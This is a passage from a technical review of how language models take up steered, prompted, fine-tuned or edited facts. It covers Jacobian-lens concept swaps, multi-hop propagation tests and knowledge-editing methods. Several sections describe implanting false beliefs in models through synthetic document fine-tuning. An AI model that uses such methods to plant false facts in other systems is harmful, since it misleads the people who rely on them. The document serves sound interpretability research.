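In the smallest and largest of these models, the swap therefore affected European countries in general. *JLence* attributes this to overlap between the countries' vectors. A question about Germany produces some activity along the "France" vector, and the swap moves that activity to the "China" vector. In the 192 Claude trials, the prompt always contained the concept that the swap removed, so they don't show whether Claude would pass the Germany test. This test is also an important control for steered facts, since a swap meant for Paris might also affect Lyon.

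The split between tasks didn't reproduce in the open models. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the language they named, but it also made them continue the passage in fluent French. Removing lens directions didn't selectively damage reasoning either. In the Qwen models, removing the most active directions at each token left reasoning intact. In Gemma-2-9B, removing a fixed set of 40 directions reduced performance on multi-step reasoning by 35.6%, but removing a random set reduced it by 31.8%.

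*JLence* suggests that smaller models use these directions for nearly everything and that only larger models use them selectively. That's plausible, but the position of the swap could also matter. Gurnee and colleagues made the language swap only at the question's tokens. A swap that stays on while a model writes would push each new word towards French. For now, the results for countries look fairly robust across models, while the evidence for the split between tasks comes mainly from Claude.

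### Swapping concepts that come from an image

A model can also get the concept from an image. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, extended the lens to vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They built one lens for the part of the model that processes the image and another for the part that combines it with the text. Both lenses produce words from the same vocabulary, so the first can label a patch of a photograph "bicycle" before the model processes the question.

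An image usually takes up far more tokens than a question, so a plain average would mostly reflect the image. In the language lens, Huang and Wang therefore gave image tokens, text tokens and formatting tokens each the same total weight. For both lenses, they counted only the effects on text positions.

They also represented each concept with a set of tokens instead of a single name. Changing these representations redirected answers on multi-step reasoning questions, and larger sets generally had stronger effects. This supports the suspicion that some failed swaps in Claude come from poor coverage of the concept. But a larger set is also more likely to include words that point to the answer. If the set for "bicycle" included "pedals", a changed answer about how the vehicle moves would be weaker evidence that the model reasoned from the new concept.

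Huang and Wang's interventions had similar effects in models of several families and sizes, even though the models were organised differently inside. That makes it less likely that concept swaps depend on something peculiar to Claude. When they followed one model through training, concepts became readable early, but the question didn't reliably control which ones were readable until later.

### Criticism and replies

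Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the study. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache call the finding a landmark in consciousness research but question how closely the J-space resembles the workspace in the brain.

One objection was that the draft they read didn't show all-or-nothing entry into the workspace. In the brain, a stimulus near the threshold of awareness tends to produce either a full response or a weak one that soon fades. They proposed presenting a stimulus at a range of strengths and checking whether the J-space switches on abruptly.

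In a similar test in the published study, Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country's name with a blend of two countries' embeddings, in sentences such as one about where the speaker's sister has always wanted to go. In early layers, the activations reflected the proportions of the blend. From around layer 38 on the 0-to-100 scale, they mostly matched one country or the other and switched sharply between them as the blend changed. Dehaene and Naccache accept this as evidence of a quick transition to one interpretation.

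The result is also relevant to steering. If a steering vector produces a mixture of Paris and Rome for the tower's city, later layers may use only one of them, and a slightly stronger vector could change many answers at once. However, Gurnee and colleagues blended the input embeddings, and a mixture created halfway through the network might behave differently.

Dehaene and Naccache also objected that a workspace of about 25 active concepts seems too large, since human working memory holds only three or four items. They suggested that several of the 25 could be words for different aspects of one idea. Gurnee and colleagues later found only one or two coherent ideas per layer and about six in total. This redundancy is a practical problem for swaps, because exchanging "spider" for "ant" may leave "web" and "silk" in place.

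These objections are mostly about the comparison with consciousness, which the swap results don't depend on. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, also wrote a commentary, which includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model.

### Why a swapped concept isn't yet a belief

Replacing "Paris" with "Rome" in a model's reasoning doesn't necessarily make the model believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The concept "Rome" can't be believed or disbelieved on its own, because it isn't a claim. The belief requires a link between the tower and Rome, which the swap may not create.

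In the French example, the model gives Beijing as the capital of France after the swap. Someone who falsely believed that the Eiffel Tower was in China would still say that the capital of France is Paris. The only belief that would fit all the swapped answers is that the word "France" refers to China.

Suppose a swap of Paris and Rome worked perfectly at every token position. The table compares the answers we would then predict with those we would predict from a model that believed the tower was in Rome. None of these answers are experimental results.

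| Question | Perfect swap | Belief that the tower is in Rome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which city is the Eiffel Tower in? | Rome | Rome |
| Which country is it in? | Italy | Italy |
| Is it in Paris? | Yes | No |
| Which city is the Louvre in? | Rome | Paris |
| Which river runs through Paris? | The Tiber | The Seine |

In the third row, the swap changes both the city the model recalls for the tower and the city named in the question from Paris to Rome. The two still match, so the model answers yes. For the same reason, it would answer no if asked whether the tower is in Rome, even just after naming Rome as the tower's city. Most multi-hop tests contain only questions like the first two, so the swap would get a perfect score on them.

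The lens also can't show whether the model has made the link. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a reading of "spider", "legs" and "eight" shows that these concepts are present but not how the model relates them. "Tower", "Rome" and "Paris" could all be active in a model that believes the tower is in Rome, in one that believes it isn't, and in one comparing the two cities.

A concept can also become active without the model accepting anything about it. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues showed Claude JavaScript code and told it to imagine the code was in Python. They ran similar tests on verb tense, parts of speech and capital letters. The instruction typically raised the imagined property in the lens by several standard deviations. But a probe for the real property, with its J-space part removed, stayed within about one standard deviation of its normal reading, whereas text that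 really had the property moved the probe by three to six standard deviations. Python was active in the model's workspace while the rest of its activations still represented JavaScript.

Exchanging Paris for Rome only at the tokens of "Eiffel Tower", and not at the word "Paris" in the question, would come closer to steering a belief. If the model then answered that the tower was in Italy and not in Paris, but still placed the Louvre in Paris, the swap would be acting like a steered fact about the tower. Researchers could then count its effect on the remaining consequence questions towards a propagation rate.

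## Facts supplied by prompt or fine-tuning as a comparison

A steered model may get a consequence question wrong because of a problem with the question. To check, researchers can state the target proposition in the same model's prompt or train the model on documents that assert it. If the model then says the Eiffel Tower is in Italy, it can answer the question, so the question doesn't explain the failure under steering. If it still says France, the failure under steering is very weak evidence that the steered belief doesn't propagate.

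In Jumle's experiment on stored facts, the models nearly always used a fact properly when the prompt stated it and rarely did when steering supplied it, so the requests didn't cause the failures under steering. Most of the experiments below have no steering condition. They show which kinds of consequence question models can answer once they have the fact, which helps in choosing questions but doesn't replace a comparison with steering on the same model.

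### Asking a model to imagine the fact

Cohen and colleagues tested the simplest method on RippleEdits by putting a sentence of the form "Imagine that Rome would have been the city of the Eiffel Tower" before each question. Because of their screening, the scores are close to propagation rates. The table gives GPT-3's scores as percentages.

| Facts changed | Logical generalization | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Relation specificity |
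| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recently added to Wikidata | 33.3 | 100 | 91.3 | 73.1 |
| Random | 69.0 | 83.3 | 89.7 | 100 |
| About popular subjects | 31.0 | 86.1 | 65.6 | 83.8 |

Judging by the compositionality I scores, a model can usually get from a supplied fact to its two-hop consequences. Averaged over all the criteria and all three sets of facts, stating the fact in the prompt scored higher than ROME, by more than 10 points in GPT-NeoX and 29 points in LLaMA. On compositionality I questions about recent facts, however, GPT-NeoX scored only 29.0% with the prompt and 54.3% after ROME edits, while LLaMA scored 74.8% with the prompt and 47.8% after ROME.

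Refusals partly explain GPT-3's low scores on logical generalization. In a sample of 100 of these questions, GPT-3 declined to answer 49, compared with 28 for LLaMA. Of LLaMA's errors after the prompt, 71% were refusals and only 11% were the old answer. After ROME edits, 45% were refusals and 20.5% were the old answer. Steering studies could usefully report the same breakdown, because a steered model that replies "unknown" rather than "France" has at least lost the old answer.

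### Passages that a model resists

A model is unlikely to reject an instruction to imagine something. Ho and colleagues studied a harder case, in which a passage asserts a falsehood and the model rejects it. They altered each passage so that the model would answer the direct question according to it, then asked screened multi-hop questions. In a second version, they also used some of the multi-hop questions when altering the passage and tested on the rest. For comparison, they tried ten written instructions telling the model to follow the passage.

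The table shows how often each model gave the answer that follows from the planted fact, on 95 to 98 test questions.

| Model | Best written instruction | Passage altered for the direct question | Passage altered for multi-hop questions too |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.1% | 16.3% | 68.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.3% | 41.1% | 67.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 43.9% | 76.5% | 87.8% |

Llama's result is especially relevant to steering because it shows that a direct answer can change without the consequences following, even when the fact is written in the prompt. On a larger set of passages, the first kind of alteration changed Llama's direct answer every time, but its answers about the consequences followed in only 16.3% of cases. The questions were not too hard for Llama, which answered more than two thirds of them correctly with the second kind of alteration.

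Gemma, by contrast, applied the planted fact in 76.5% of the multi-hop questions even when the alteration targeted only the direct question. How far a change spreads therefore depends on the model as well as the method, so a steering result from one model may not hold for another. The test used only 20 passages per model, and the instruction scores are somewhat inflated because Ho and colleagues chose the best instruction after seeing the results.

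They also tried a published steering method that pushes a model to rely on its context instead of its memory. With its accompanying instructions, the method changed about 96% to 98% of direct answers on their main set of passages. They don't report its results on the multi-hop questions, which would have directly compared steering with a supplied fact.

### Training on documents that assume the fact

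A model can reread a fact in its prompt. If fine-tuning puts the fact into the weights instead, the model has to recall it like any other fact. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and weight editing on 24 false facts. They gave Llama 3.3 70B one fact at a time, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F.

For each fact, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true. They used this description in three ways:

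- For prompting, Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts, and they kept the most effective one.
- For weight editing, they split the description into single-sentence claims and applied AlphaEdit to each.
- For synthetic document fine-tuning, they trained the model on 40,000 generated documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that supported the fact. They mixed in 40,000 ordinary web documents.

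They then tested three kinds of consequence.

| Test | What the model has to do | Example for the cake fact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Downstream tasks | Complete a job to which the fact is relevant | Write code for a smart oven |
| Causal implications | Answer a question about an effect of the fact | Describe temperature-related safety rules for a commercial bakery |
| Fermi estimates | Make a rough calculation that depends on the fact | Estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget |

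The maintenance question requires a fairly long chain of reasoning, since hotter ovens may wear out sooner and so cost more to maintain.

Slocum and colleagues found that prompting and document training both led the model to use the false facts in all three tests. In the downstream tasks, the effect was weaker for blatantly false facts. AlphaEdit did poorly on all three tests. It often installed one aspect or consequence of a fact without the rest, and making more edits per claim didn't reliably help. In one case, a model that had learned a false law of gravity from documents changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

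So a 70-billion-parameter model can draw quite distant consequences from a false fact. If a steering vector for the cake fact failed on the same questions in the same model, researchers would look for the cause in the vector or in how they applied it. AlphaEdit's failure shows that changing the weights isn't enough. The documents presumably helped by presenting the fact in many settings.

However, the scores aren't propagation rates. A second language model judged whether each reply fitted the false world or the real one, and Slocum and colleagues left out ambiguous replies. They also didn't limit the count to facts where the direct answer had changed. For events after the model's training data ended, even the unmodified model often agreed with the false version, because the real events were surprising. Only the increase over that baseline could be an effect of the intervention.

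A bigger worry is that the documents may have contained the answers. They elaborated on a description of the false world that already included some of its implications. If a document mentioned that bakeries now replace their ovens more often, the model could recall this instead of working it out. SAKE's consequence prompts raised the same problem.

Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied how many different prompts they used to generate them. Using more prompts made little difference to the model's answers to direct questions but greatly improved its answers about consequences. They conclude that varied documents make the model integrate the fact with what it already knows. But varied documents are also likely to mention more of the consequences, which could explain the improvement. Searching the documents for the test answers would help to distinguish between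 the two explanations.

Training can also make a model mention a fact where it isn't relevant. One model trained on a false account of a drug for the nerve disease ALS brought up the drug when asked about choosing a career in health policy. A judge might mistake such a mention for a consequence of the fact, just as it might wrongly pass a vector that only boosts related words. Including ordinary web text in the training data and putting a marker at the start of each training document reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

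Training on documents doesn't always carry over to a belief's consequences, either. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports on models trained with synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The training changed the sentiment they expressed on directly related questions but not their behaviour on downstream tasks or loosely related questions. Those tests measured attitudes as well as facts, which may explain part of the difference from the cake results.

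### Reading the consequences with a probe

An informal experiment on Llama 3 models with three and eight billion parameters tested whether training on a false claim changed how the models internally represented its consequences. Each model was trained on documents asserting one of three false claims: wrong instructions for baking cakes, the discovery of a new dwarf planet, or a theory that the results of mathematical expressions depend on where you are. Before and after training, a truth probe estimated how strongly the model represented statements as true. The statements comprised 20 that the claim should make more likely, 20 negations of such statements, and 20 unrelated controls.

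The table shows how much the probe's average probability changed.

| False claim | 3B, claim itself | 3B, consequences | 3B, negations | 8B, claim itself | 8B, consequences | 8B, negations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cake instructions | +0.53 | +0.27 | −0.06 | +0.38 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Dwarf planet | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0.00 | +0.09 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Mathematics | +0.21 | +0.10 | −0.22 | +0.54 | +0.16 | −0.26 |

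In the smaller model, the consequences of all three claims became more probable, but the probabilities of unrelated statements changed too, so some of the increase may be unrelated to the claims. In the larger model, the unrelated statements stayed largely stable, but only the claim about mathematics clearly propagated to its consequences. A score based on consequences alone would have favoured the smaller model despite its lack of specificity.

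The dwarf planet claim is a poor test because the probe already gave it a probability of 0.94 in the smaller model and 0.85 in the larger one, which left little room for an increase. The claim's consequences are also only probable. For example, a model could reasonably accept a new dwarf planet without believing that schools updated their science curricula in 2025.

Training on false claims also made the probe worse at separating plain truths from plain falsehoods. In the larger model, the gap between their average probabilities fell from 0.88 to about 0.73. If every reading drifts towards the middle, unlikely consequences will rise and likely negations will fall, which could look like propagation. But this can't explain the smaller model's result for cakes, where the consequences moved away from the middle, from 0.48 to 0.75. All of these figures are probe readings rather than answers given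 by the models.

### One model for any supplied fact

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, combined prompting with document training. They trained models, mainly Qwen3-8B, on documents about many false facts, with each document's fact in a marked field at the start of the prompt. They then put a new false fact in the field and asked questions about it. The models had never trained on the test facts, so the documents couldn't have revealed the consequences of those facts. This avoids the main doubt about the cake results.

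Sutradhar and Roger define the belief rate as the share of replies that act on the fact without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions about the fact, they report that this rate rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. In an appendix, they give a rate of 0.54 after 100 facts for replies that don't cite the prompt, so the 0.65 and 0.86 figures may include some replies that do. The test facts came from the same generator as the training facts. On 50 facts taken from RippleEdits and a fact-checking dataset, the rate was lower, about 0.16 after 100 training facts and 0.6 after 4,000.

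Those figures are for direct questions and shouldn't be read as evidence of propagation. For consequences, Sutradhar and Roger asked six causal questions and eight Fermi questions about each of 25 facts, and compared their model with models trained separately on each fact:

- On causal questions, their model did nearly as well as the separately trained ones, except on facts about events after its original training data ended.
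- On Fermi questions, the results were similar, with the same exception.

They suggest that the model attributes those recent events to the prompt because it has no earlier knowledge of them. The model cited the prompt far more often on downstream tasks than on the other two kinds of question.

The belief rate is stricter than a study of steering needs. A reply such as "Italy, according to the facts provided" fails Sutradhar and Roger's test, but it shows that the question is answerable and that the model can make the inference. The original model often replied this way.

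Some of the consequence questions are also easier than their names suggest. One false fact is that New York City is the capital of Canada and is in the Himalayas, and the matching Fermi question is how high Canada's capital is above sea level. Another question is how many years separate two events "based on this account", wording that encourages the model to reason from the supplied text whether or not it believes that text.

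### Using a premise without believing it

A person who knows that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris can still say which country it would be in if it were in Rome. A model can do the same with a fact in its prompt, so correct answers about the fact's consequences show that the model can use the fact as a premise, but not that it believes the fact. A prompted model can therefore be used to check whether a question is answerable, but not as a standard for belief.

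Slocum and colleagues found clear signs of this difference when they told models to answer according to what they actually believed, not what they had been taught. Prompted models often abandoned the false fact, while most document-trained models kept it. A model explicitly told to pretend that a fact was true also did well on ordinary questions but badly when told to scrutinise its reasoning. These follow-up tests used questions about the fact itself, so it is unclear whether answers about its consequences would also have reverted.

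Document training doesn't completely remove the problem. The model trained on a false law of gravity used the law to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Testing the model only on physics problems would not have revealed this inconsistency.

Truth probes didn't distinguish a premise from a belief either. After either prompting or document training, standard probes classified most of the false facts as true and the real ones as false, even though the prompted models stopped asserting many of the false facts under pressure.

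The Jacobian lens was more informative. Sutradhar and Roger counted how many of its ten highest-ranked words meant something like "false" or "wrong" just after the supplied fact. In the original model, the average was 0.534 for false facts and 0.007 for true ones, which suggests that the model usually represented false facts as false. Yet in a separate test on 80 false facts, 30% of the same model's replies followed the fact, and most of those cited the prompt. In those replies, the model seems to have reasoned from a premise it represented as false.

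After training, the average reading for false facts fell to 0.013. This is consistent with the model accepting them, but training may also have suppressed the signal. For false statements in the prompt outside the special field, the average fell from 1.74 in the original model to between 0.31 and 0.34 in the trained ones. Before the model was trained further to stop citing the prompt, the reading also didn't predict which facts it would keep defending when a user objected.

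A larger model did not treat the supplied facts more like its own knowledge either. With 27 billion parameters and 1,000 or more training facts, it followed about 90% of them, but in at most 20% of cases it did so without citing the prompt.

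## Where propagation stops and what that says about storage

Suppose a steered model says the Eiffel Tower is in Rome but still names the Seine as the river running through the tower's city. Somewhere between the steered activation and the answer, the model stopped using Rome. Researchers have looked for that point by tracing how models process two-hop questions layer by layer, mostly in unmodified or weight-edited models. A steered model uses the same layers to answer, so the results suggest where steering can work and what a failure might reveal about how the model stores the tower's location.

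### Two lookups in order

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, used prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". To complete it, a model has to get from the song to John Lennon (the bridge entity) and then from Lennon to Yoko Ono. They built 82,020 such prompts from Wikidata and removed those that a model could complete from part of the wording, for example by answering "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of Imagine is". They then compared prompts that a model completed correctly with prompts that it got wrong despite knowing both facts.

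They used Patchscopes, a method that makes a model describe its own activations, to find where each entity appears. They copied an activation from the song prompt into a second prompt, which lists a few names with short descriptions and ends in a placeholder. Then they let the model continue the text. If it wrote about John Lennon, they counted the activation as encoding him. The table shows the average layer at which each entity first appeared when the model's answer was correct.

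| Model | Layers | Bridge entity, at the end of "Imagine" | Answer, at the end of the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 16.2 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 13.5 |

In every model, the bridge entity appeared before the answer. These averages leave out many prompts, because Patchscopes found the bridge entity in only 46% to 75% of them and the answer in 71% to 86%. Between the two lookups, information about the bridge entity has to move to the end of the prompt. Biran and colleagues detected this transfer in 78% to 97% of correct cases, mostly in the middle layers, by blocking attention between the two positions and reading the activations in other ways.

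Once a representation of Lennon has formed, only the remaining layers can retrieve his spouse's name. If it forms too late, or if those layers don't store the fact about his spouse in a usable form, the model fails even though it contains both facts.

To test this explanation, Biran and colleagues took an activation from a later layer, inserted it at the same position in an earlier layer, and reran the rest of the model. This "back-patching" effectively gives the model extra layers. It produced the correct answer in 32% to 66% of the failed cases, depending on the model and the position.

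Those figures are upper limits because a case counted as rescued if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 pairs. In failed cases, the bridge entity appeared three layers later than usual in LLaMA 3 8B, but only 0.2 layers later in LLaMA 2 7B and slightly earlier in two other models. A late first hop therefore probably explains only some failures.

For steering, this ordering favours a change in an early layer, as in REMEDI, over one in the final layer, as in SAKE.

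### When the answer appears first

*Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied Patchscopes to chains of two, three and four facts from MQuAKE. If a model works through the hops one at a time, the final answer should appear last. In Llama 3 8B, this held for two-hop questions. The bridge entity appeared at the subject's last token at layer 4.6 on average, and the answer appeared at the end of the question at layer 10.1. On four-hop questions the order reversed, with the answer at layer 4.2 and the first bridge entity at layer 5.6.

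The results for GPT-J were less clear. On four-hop questions, the average order was still as expected, with the first bridge entity at layer 5.4 and the answer at layer 9.5, but the model answered both the full question and every separate hop correctly in only 42 cases.

The paper's explanation is that early layers recall many things associated with the question's words, including likely final answers, and that attention in later layers selects among them. An answer recalled this way could bias the model's choice without any step-by-step reasoning.

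Liu and colleagues tested whether the early answers affect the output. They added noise to the subject's embedding, copied single activations from that run into a normal one, and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. In GPT-J, disturbing early activations at the end of the question did more damage than disturbing those at the subject. In Llama 3 it did much less, even though the reversal was clearer there. So an early answer that Patchscopes can read may have little influence on the output.

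Both papers find the usual order on two-hop questions. The longer questions differ in how much a model can guess from the wording. If a question ends by asking for a country's continent, only a few answers are possible, so an early layer could favour "Europe" before any layer has identified the country. Biran and colleagues removed prompts that a model could complete from part of the wording, while Liu and colleagues kept questions only if the model answered both the full question and each separate hop correctly. Most plausibly, models look facts up in order and also guess from the wording, and guessing matters more as questions get longer.

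Long chains are a worse test of steering than they seem. If a model steered to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome is asked for the national anthem of the country where the tower stands, the words "anthem" and "Eiffel Tower" might trigger "La Marseillaise" before any layer has used the steered city. The model could then give the old answer even though it can reason from Rome to Italy to the Italian anthem.

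### Changes that miss the second lookup

The second lookup uses whatever bridge entity it receives. Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *CaKE*, gave models the prompt "The official currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located is" and replaced the representation of France at the last token with one of China. The replacement counted as successful if the answer changed to the renminbi. Over a set of such prompts, replacing the entity succeeded in 85% of cases in Llama 3 8B and 97% in Qwen2.5-7B. Replacing the relation instead, such as "official currency" with "capital", succeeded in about 56% and 55% of cases, respectively.

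Yao and colleagues then studied multi-hop questions that a model got wrong despite knowing both facts. They found two patterns in Llama 3 8B:

- Sometimes the model could get from the same bridge entity to the same answer in a differently worded chain. In these cases the last token encoded the bridge entity 60% of the time but the answer only 23% of the time. Back-patching helped most here, which suggests that the bridge entity was present but too weak.
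- Sometimes the model failed in every chain through that bridge entity. The bridge entity then reached the last token in only 18% of cases, and on average at layer 21 instead of layer 13. Copying it there from the earlier position usually helped more than back-patching.

Steering the model toward Rome could influence its direct answer but still fail to bring up the Tiber, either because the effect is too weak or because it never reaches the position where the model retrieves the river.

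Weight edits show the effect of depth more directly, because each method changes a known part of the network. In *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied facts such as the capital of Spain in GPT-J. When a question names Spain, the model retrieves the capital in early feed-forward layers, at the word "Spain". When a question asks for the capital of Pablo Picasso's country of citizenship, the model must first infer Spain. Information about Spain then peaks at the last token around layers 15 to 17 of 28, and information about the capital peaks there around layers 21 to 24. Weakening the representation of the inferred country around layers 17 to 19 reduced the probability of the correct capital, while weakening that of an unrelated word did not.

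Zhang and colleagues then edited early layers with PMET, a method related to ROME. The table compares their results with those of Yao and colleagues, who tested ROME and WISE (which edits a late layer). Figures are percentages of two-hop questions answered correctly after the edit.

| Model and method | Edited layers | Edited fact is the first hop | Edited fact is the second hop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
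| GPT-J, PMET | Early | 64.3 | 2.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, ROME | Early | 16.7 | 7.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ROME | Early | 10.6 | 8.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, WISE | Late | 49.9 | 67.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, WISE | Late | 8.3 | 33.6 |

Editing early layers works better when a question uses the edited fact in its first hop, and editing late layers works better when the fact comes in the second. The difference is very large for PMET, and not because second-hop questions are much harder. Before the edit, GPT-J answered 50.6% of first-hop questions and 41.7% of second-hop questions correctly.

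An edit to early layers that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome would therefore have a fair chance of changing the answer about the river, because the question names the tower and the model retrieves its city early. It would probably not change the answer about the restaurant Le Jules Verne, because the model identifies the tower as the restaurant's location only after the edited layers.

But depth isn't the only difference between these questions. An early edit takes effect when the model processes the subject's name, and in the restaurant question the name never appears. Zhang and colleagues tried to fix the problem with a second edit and varied how they made it. On a subset of MQuAKE, the results were:

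| Second edit | Multi-hop accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 15.9% |
| Deeper layers, using prompts that name the subject | 17.7% |
| Early layers, using two-hop prompts | 15.1% |
| Deeper layers, using two-hop prompts | 28.4% |

The second edit helped substantially only when it changed deeper layers and used prompts in which the model had to infer the subject. How the model represents the tower therefore seems to matter, as well as the depth of the edit. Zhang and colleagues built the two-hop prompts from MQuAKE's own facts, so some of the gain may come from the prompts' similarity to the test questions.

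### Facts a model can state but not use

Models also fail when the edited fact is the first hop. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) tested whether the problem lies in the second lookup or in the bridge entity it receives. Shi takes the term "two-hop curse" from Balesni, Korbak and Evans and uses it for cases where a model can repeat a fact it learned in training but can't combine it with another.

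Shi tested three models of seven or eight billion parameters on 213 MQuAKE questions where the answer is never the new object. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models recalled the new fact at least 97% of the time but answered only 30% of these questions correctly. They answered 51% to 54% correctly on the same chains with the original facts.

CaKE, a method from Yao and colleagues, trains models on puzzles that require using the new fact, such as finding the page of a book on which someone's new country appears. In their tests on MQuAKE, it raised Llama 3 8B's multi-hop accuracy to 57%, compared with 18% for ROME. On Shi's 213 questions, it scored only 27% to 34%, about the same as ordinary fine-tuning. Most of the two-hop questions in Shi's standard test have the new object as their answer, so a method can score well on that test by learning to say that object.

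Shi then examined how the model represents the bridge entity. If someone's citizenship changes from France to Japan, the activation at the end of "the country of citizenship of" that person should come to resemble the model's activation when it reads about Japan. After fine-tuning, it mostly didn't. In Qwen2.5-7B, at the layer where the second lookup finishes using the bridge entity, the activation was closer to the new entity than to the old one in only 38% of questions, compared with 23% before training.

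Replacing that one activation with the original model's activation for the new entity raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 21–28% (depending on how Shi had trained the model) to about 55%. Inserting the activation for the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. The model therefore still had the second fact and could use it, but fine-tuning had not given it a usable bridge entity.

Shi's remedy adds a term to the training objective:

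L_read = ‖h_t(d) − e_t(o)‖² / ‖e_t(o)‖²

Here h_t(d) is the layer-t activation at the end of a description d, such as "the country of citizenship of" the person. The target, e_t(o), is the original model's activation for the new object o in a sentence such as "This is about Japan". Another term keeps the activations for a few other people unchanged. Models trained this way answered 62% to 71% of the questions, more than they did with their original knowledge. Under a stricter score, which rejects replies that also name the bridge entity or the old answer, they got 45% to 53%, compared with 30% to 37% for the original facts.

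Accuracy depended heavily on what the bridge activation resembled. When Shi kept the rest of the method the same but pulled the activation towards the direction that makes the model say "Japan", accuracy was only 22% to 23%. A steering vector that strongly promotes the word "Rome" could likewise flip every direct answer without giving the second lookup a usable input. The Claude swaps did work with vectors named after words, but those vectors came from the Jacobian lens, which can give quite different directions from the output layer alone.

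Shi's paper is a single-author preprint about changes to weights, but the pattern held in a 14-billion-parameter model, where ordinary fine-tuning reached 38% and the new method reached 78%.

### Gradients that predict which answers move

If two facts depend on the same weights, a change to one should affect the other. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, turned this idea into a measurement. Let q_x and a_x be a question and answer about the fact to be edited, and q_y and a_y those for a related fact. For a model with weights θ,

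GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇_θ P(a_x | q_x), ∇_θ P(a_y | q_y))

Each gradient shows how changing each weight would affect the probability of an answer. The cosine between the two gradients is close to 1 if the same weight changes would raise both probabilities.

Qin and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B with ROME and MEMIT, then tested them on RippleEdits questions. GradSim correlated with how well an edit carried over to its consequences, with coefficients as high as 0.85. The correlation was not significant on the control questions, whose answers shouldn't change. The results form two clusters, which Qin and colleagues attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits, so part of the correlation may reflect the gap between those groups.

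High gradient similarity predicts that two answers will change together, but not that both changes will be correct. After an edit made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for the fact and its negation were very similar. The paper's abstract links such failures to low similarity, but its results on negation show the opposite. Models also tended to answer "Syria" when asked what language DiCaprio speaks, and "Syria" had a higher gradient similarity to that question than the correct answer, "Arabic". Shi saw the same kind of error when the fine-tuned models were asked for the new country's head of state and named the country instead.

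Qin and colleagues point out that they found a correlation and not a cause. Their gradients also describe weights, which steering leaves alone. A comparable calculation for steering would use the gradient with respect to the steered activation h. For a small vector v,

Δ log P(answer) ≈ v · ∇_h log P(answer)

Researchers could calculate this for "Rome", "Italy" and "the Tiber" before steering to see which answers the vector should raise directly. The approximation will be poor for the large vectors that many steering experiments need.

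### Five ways to store the tower's location

When a consequence question keeps its old answer, the model may be drawing on a record that the steering didn't affect. There are at least five possibilities:

- **One shared record.** Every use of the tower's location depends on the same representation.
- **Copies at several depths.** Early layers and later layers each hold the fact, and steering affects only one copy.
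- **One-way records.** The model can get from the tower to its city but not from the city to the tower.
- **Memorised composite answers.** The model has learned "the river by the Eiffel Tower is the Seine" as a fact of its own.
- **Separate routes.** The model uses one representation to report the city and another to continue a text set there.

Suppose steering has changed the direct answer to "Rome", acting on an early copy of the fact if the model stores several. Each possibility then predicts a different pattern of answers.

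| Storage | River through the tower's city | City of Le Jules Verne | Famous iron tower in Rome | Story set under the tower |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One shared record | Tiber | Rome | Eiffel Tower | Roman streets |
| Copies at several depths | Tiber | Paris | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |
| One-way records | Tiber | Rome | No such tower | Roman streets |
| Memorised composite answers | Seine | Paris | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |
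| Separate routes | Tiber | Rome | Eiffel Tower | Parisian streets |

Othello-GPT is the best example of a shared record, because changing its represented board changed nearly all the legal moves. For ordinary facts, the results on edited layers are evidence against a shared record. Llama 3 8B did better on first-hop questions after an early edit but on second-hop questions after a late one, which is hard to explain if both questions draw on a single record.

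Those results fit a model that stores copies of a fact at several depths. There is also a general reason to expect copies, since a model that can use the capital of Spain as either the first or the second hop has to find it early in one case and late in the other. But an edit that responds only to the subject's name would produce much the same pattern. When Shi tested AlphaEdit, which also changes early layers, Qwen2.5-7B answered 58% of questions when the edited fact was the first hop and 9% when it was the second. Shi attributes this to the edit being tied to the named subject. The steering scores on RippleEdits can't distinguish the two explanations either, because the answer to a second-hop question there is always the new object.

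The studies of layers all test chains in the forward direction, so they provide little evidence on whether models store facts in one direction only. The main evidence for one-way storage is still the research cited in *PropMEND* on models that can't reverse a fact they know. When a steered model fails a reverse question, the reason may only be that researchers added the vector at the words "Eiffel Tower", which the question doesn't contain.

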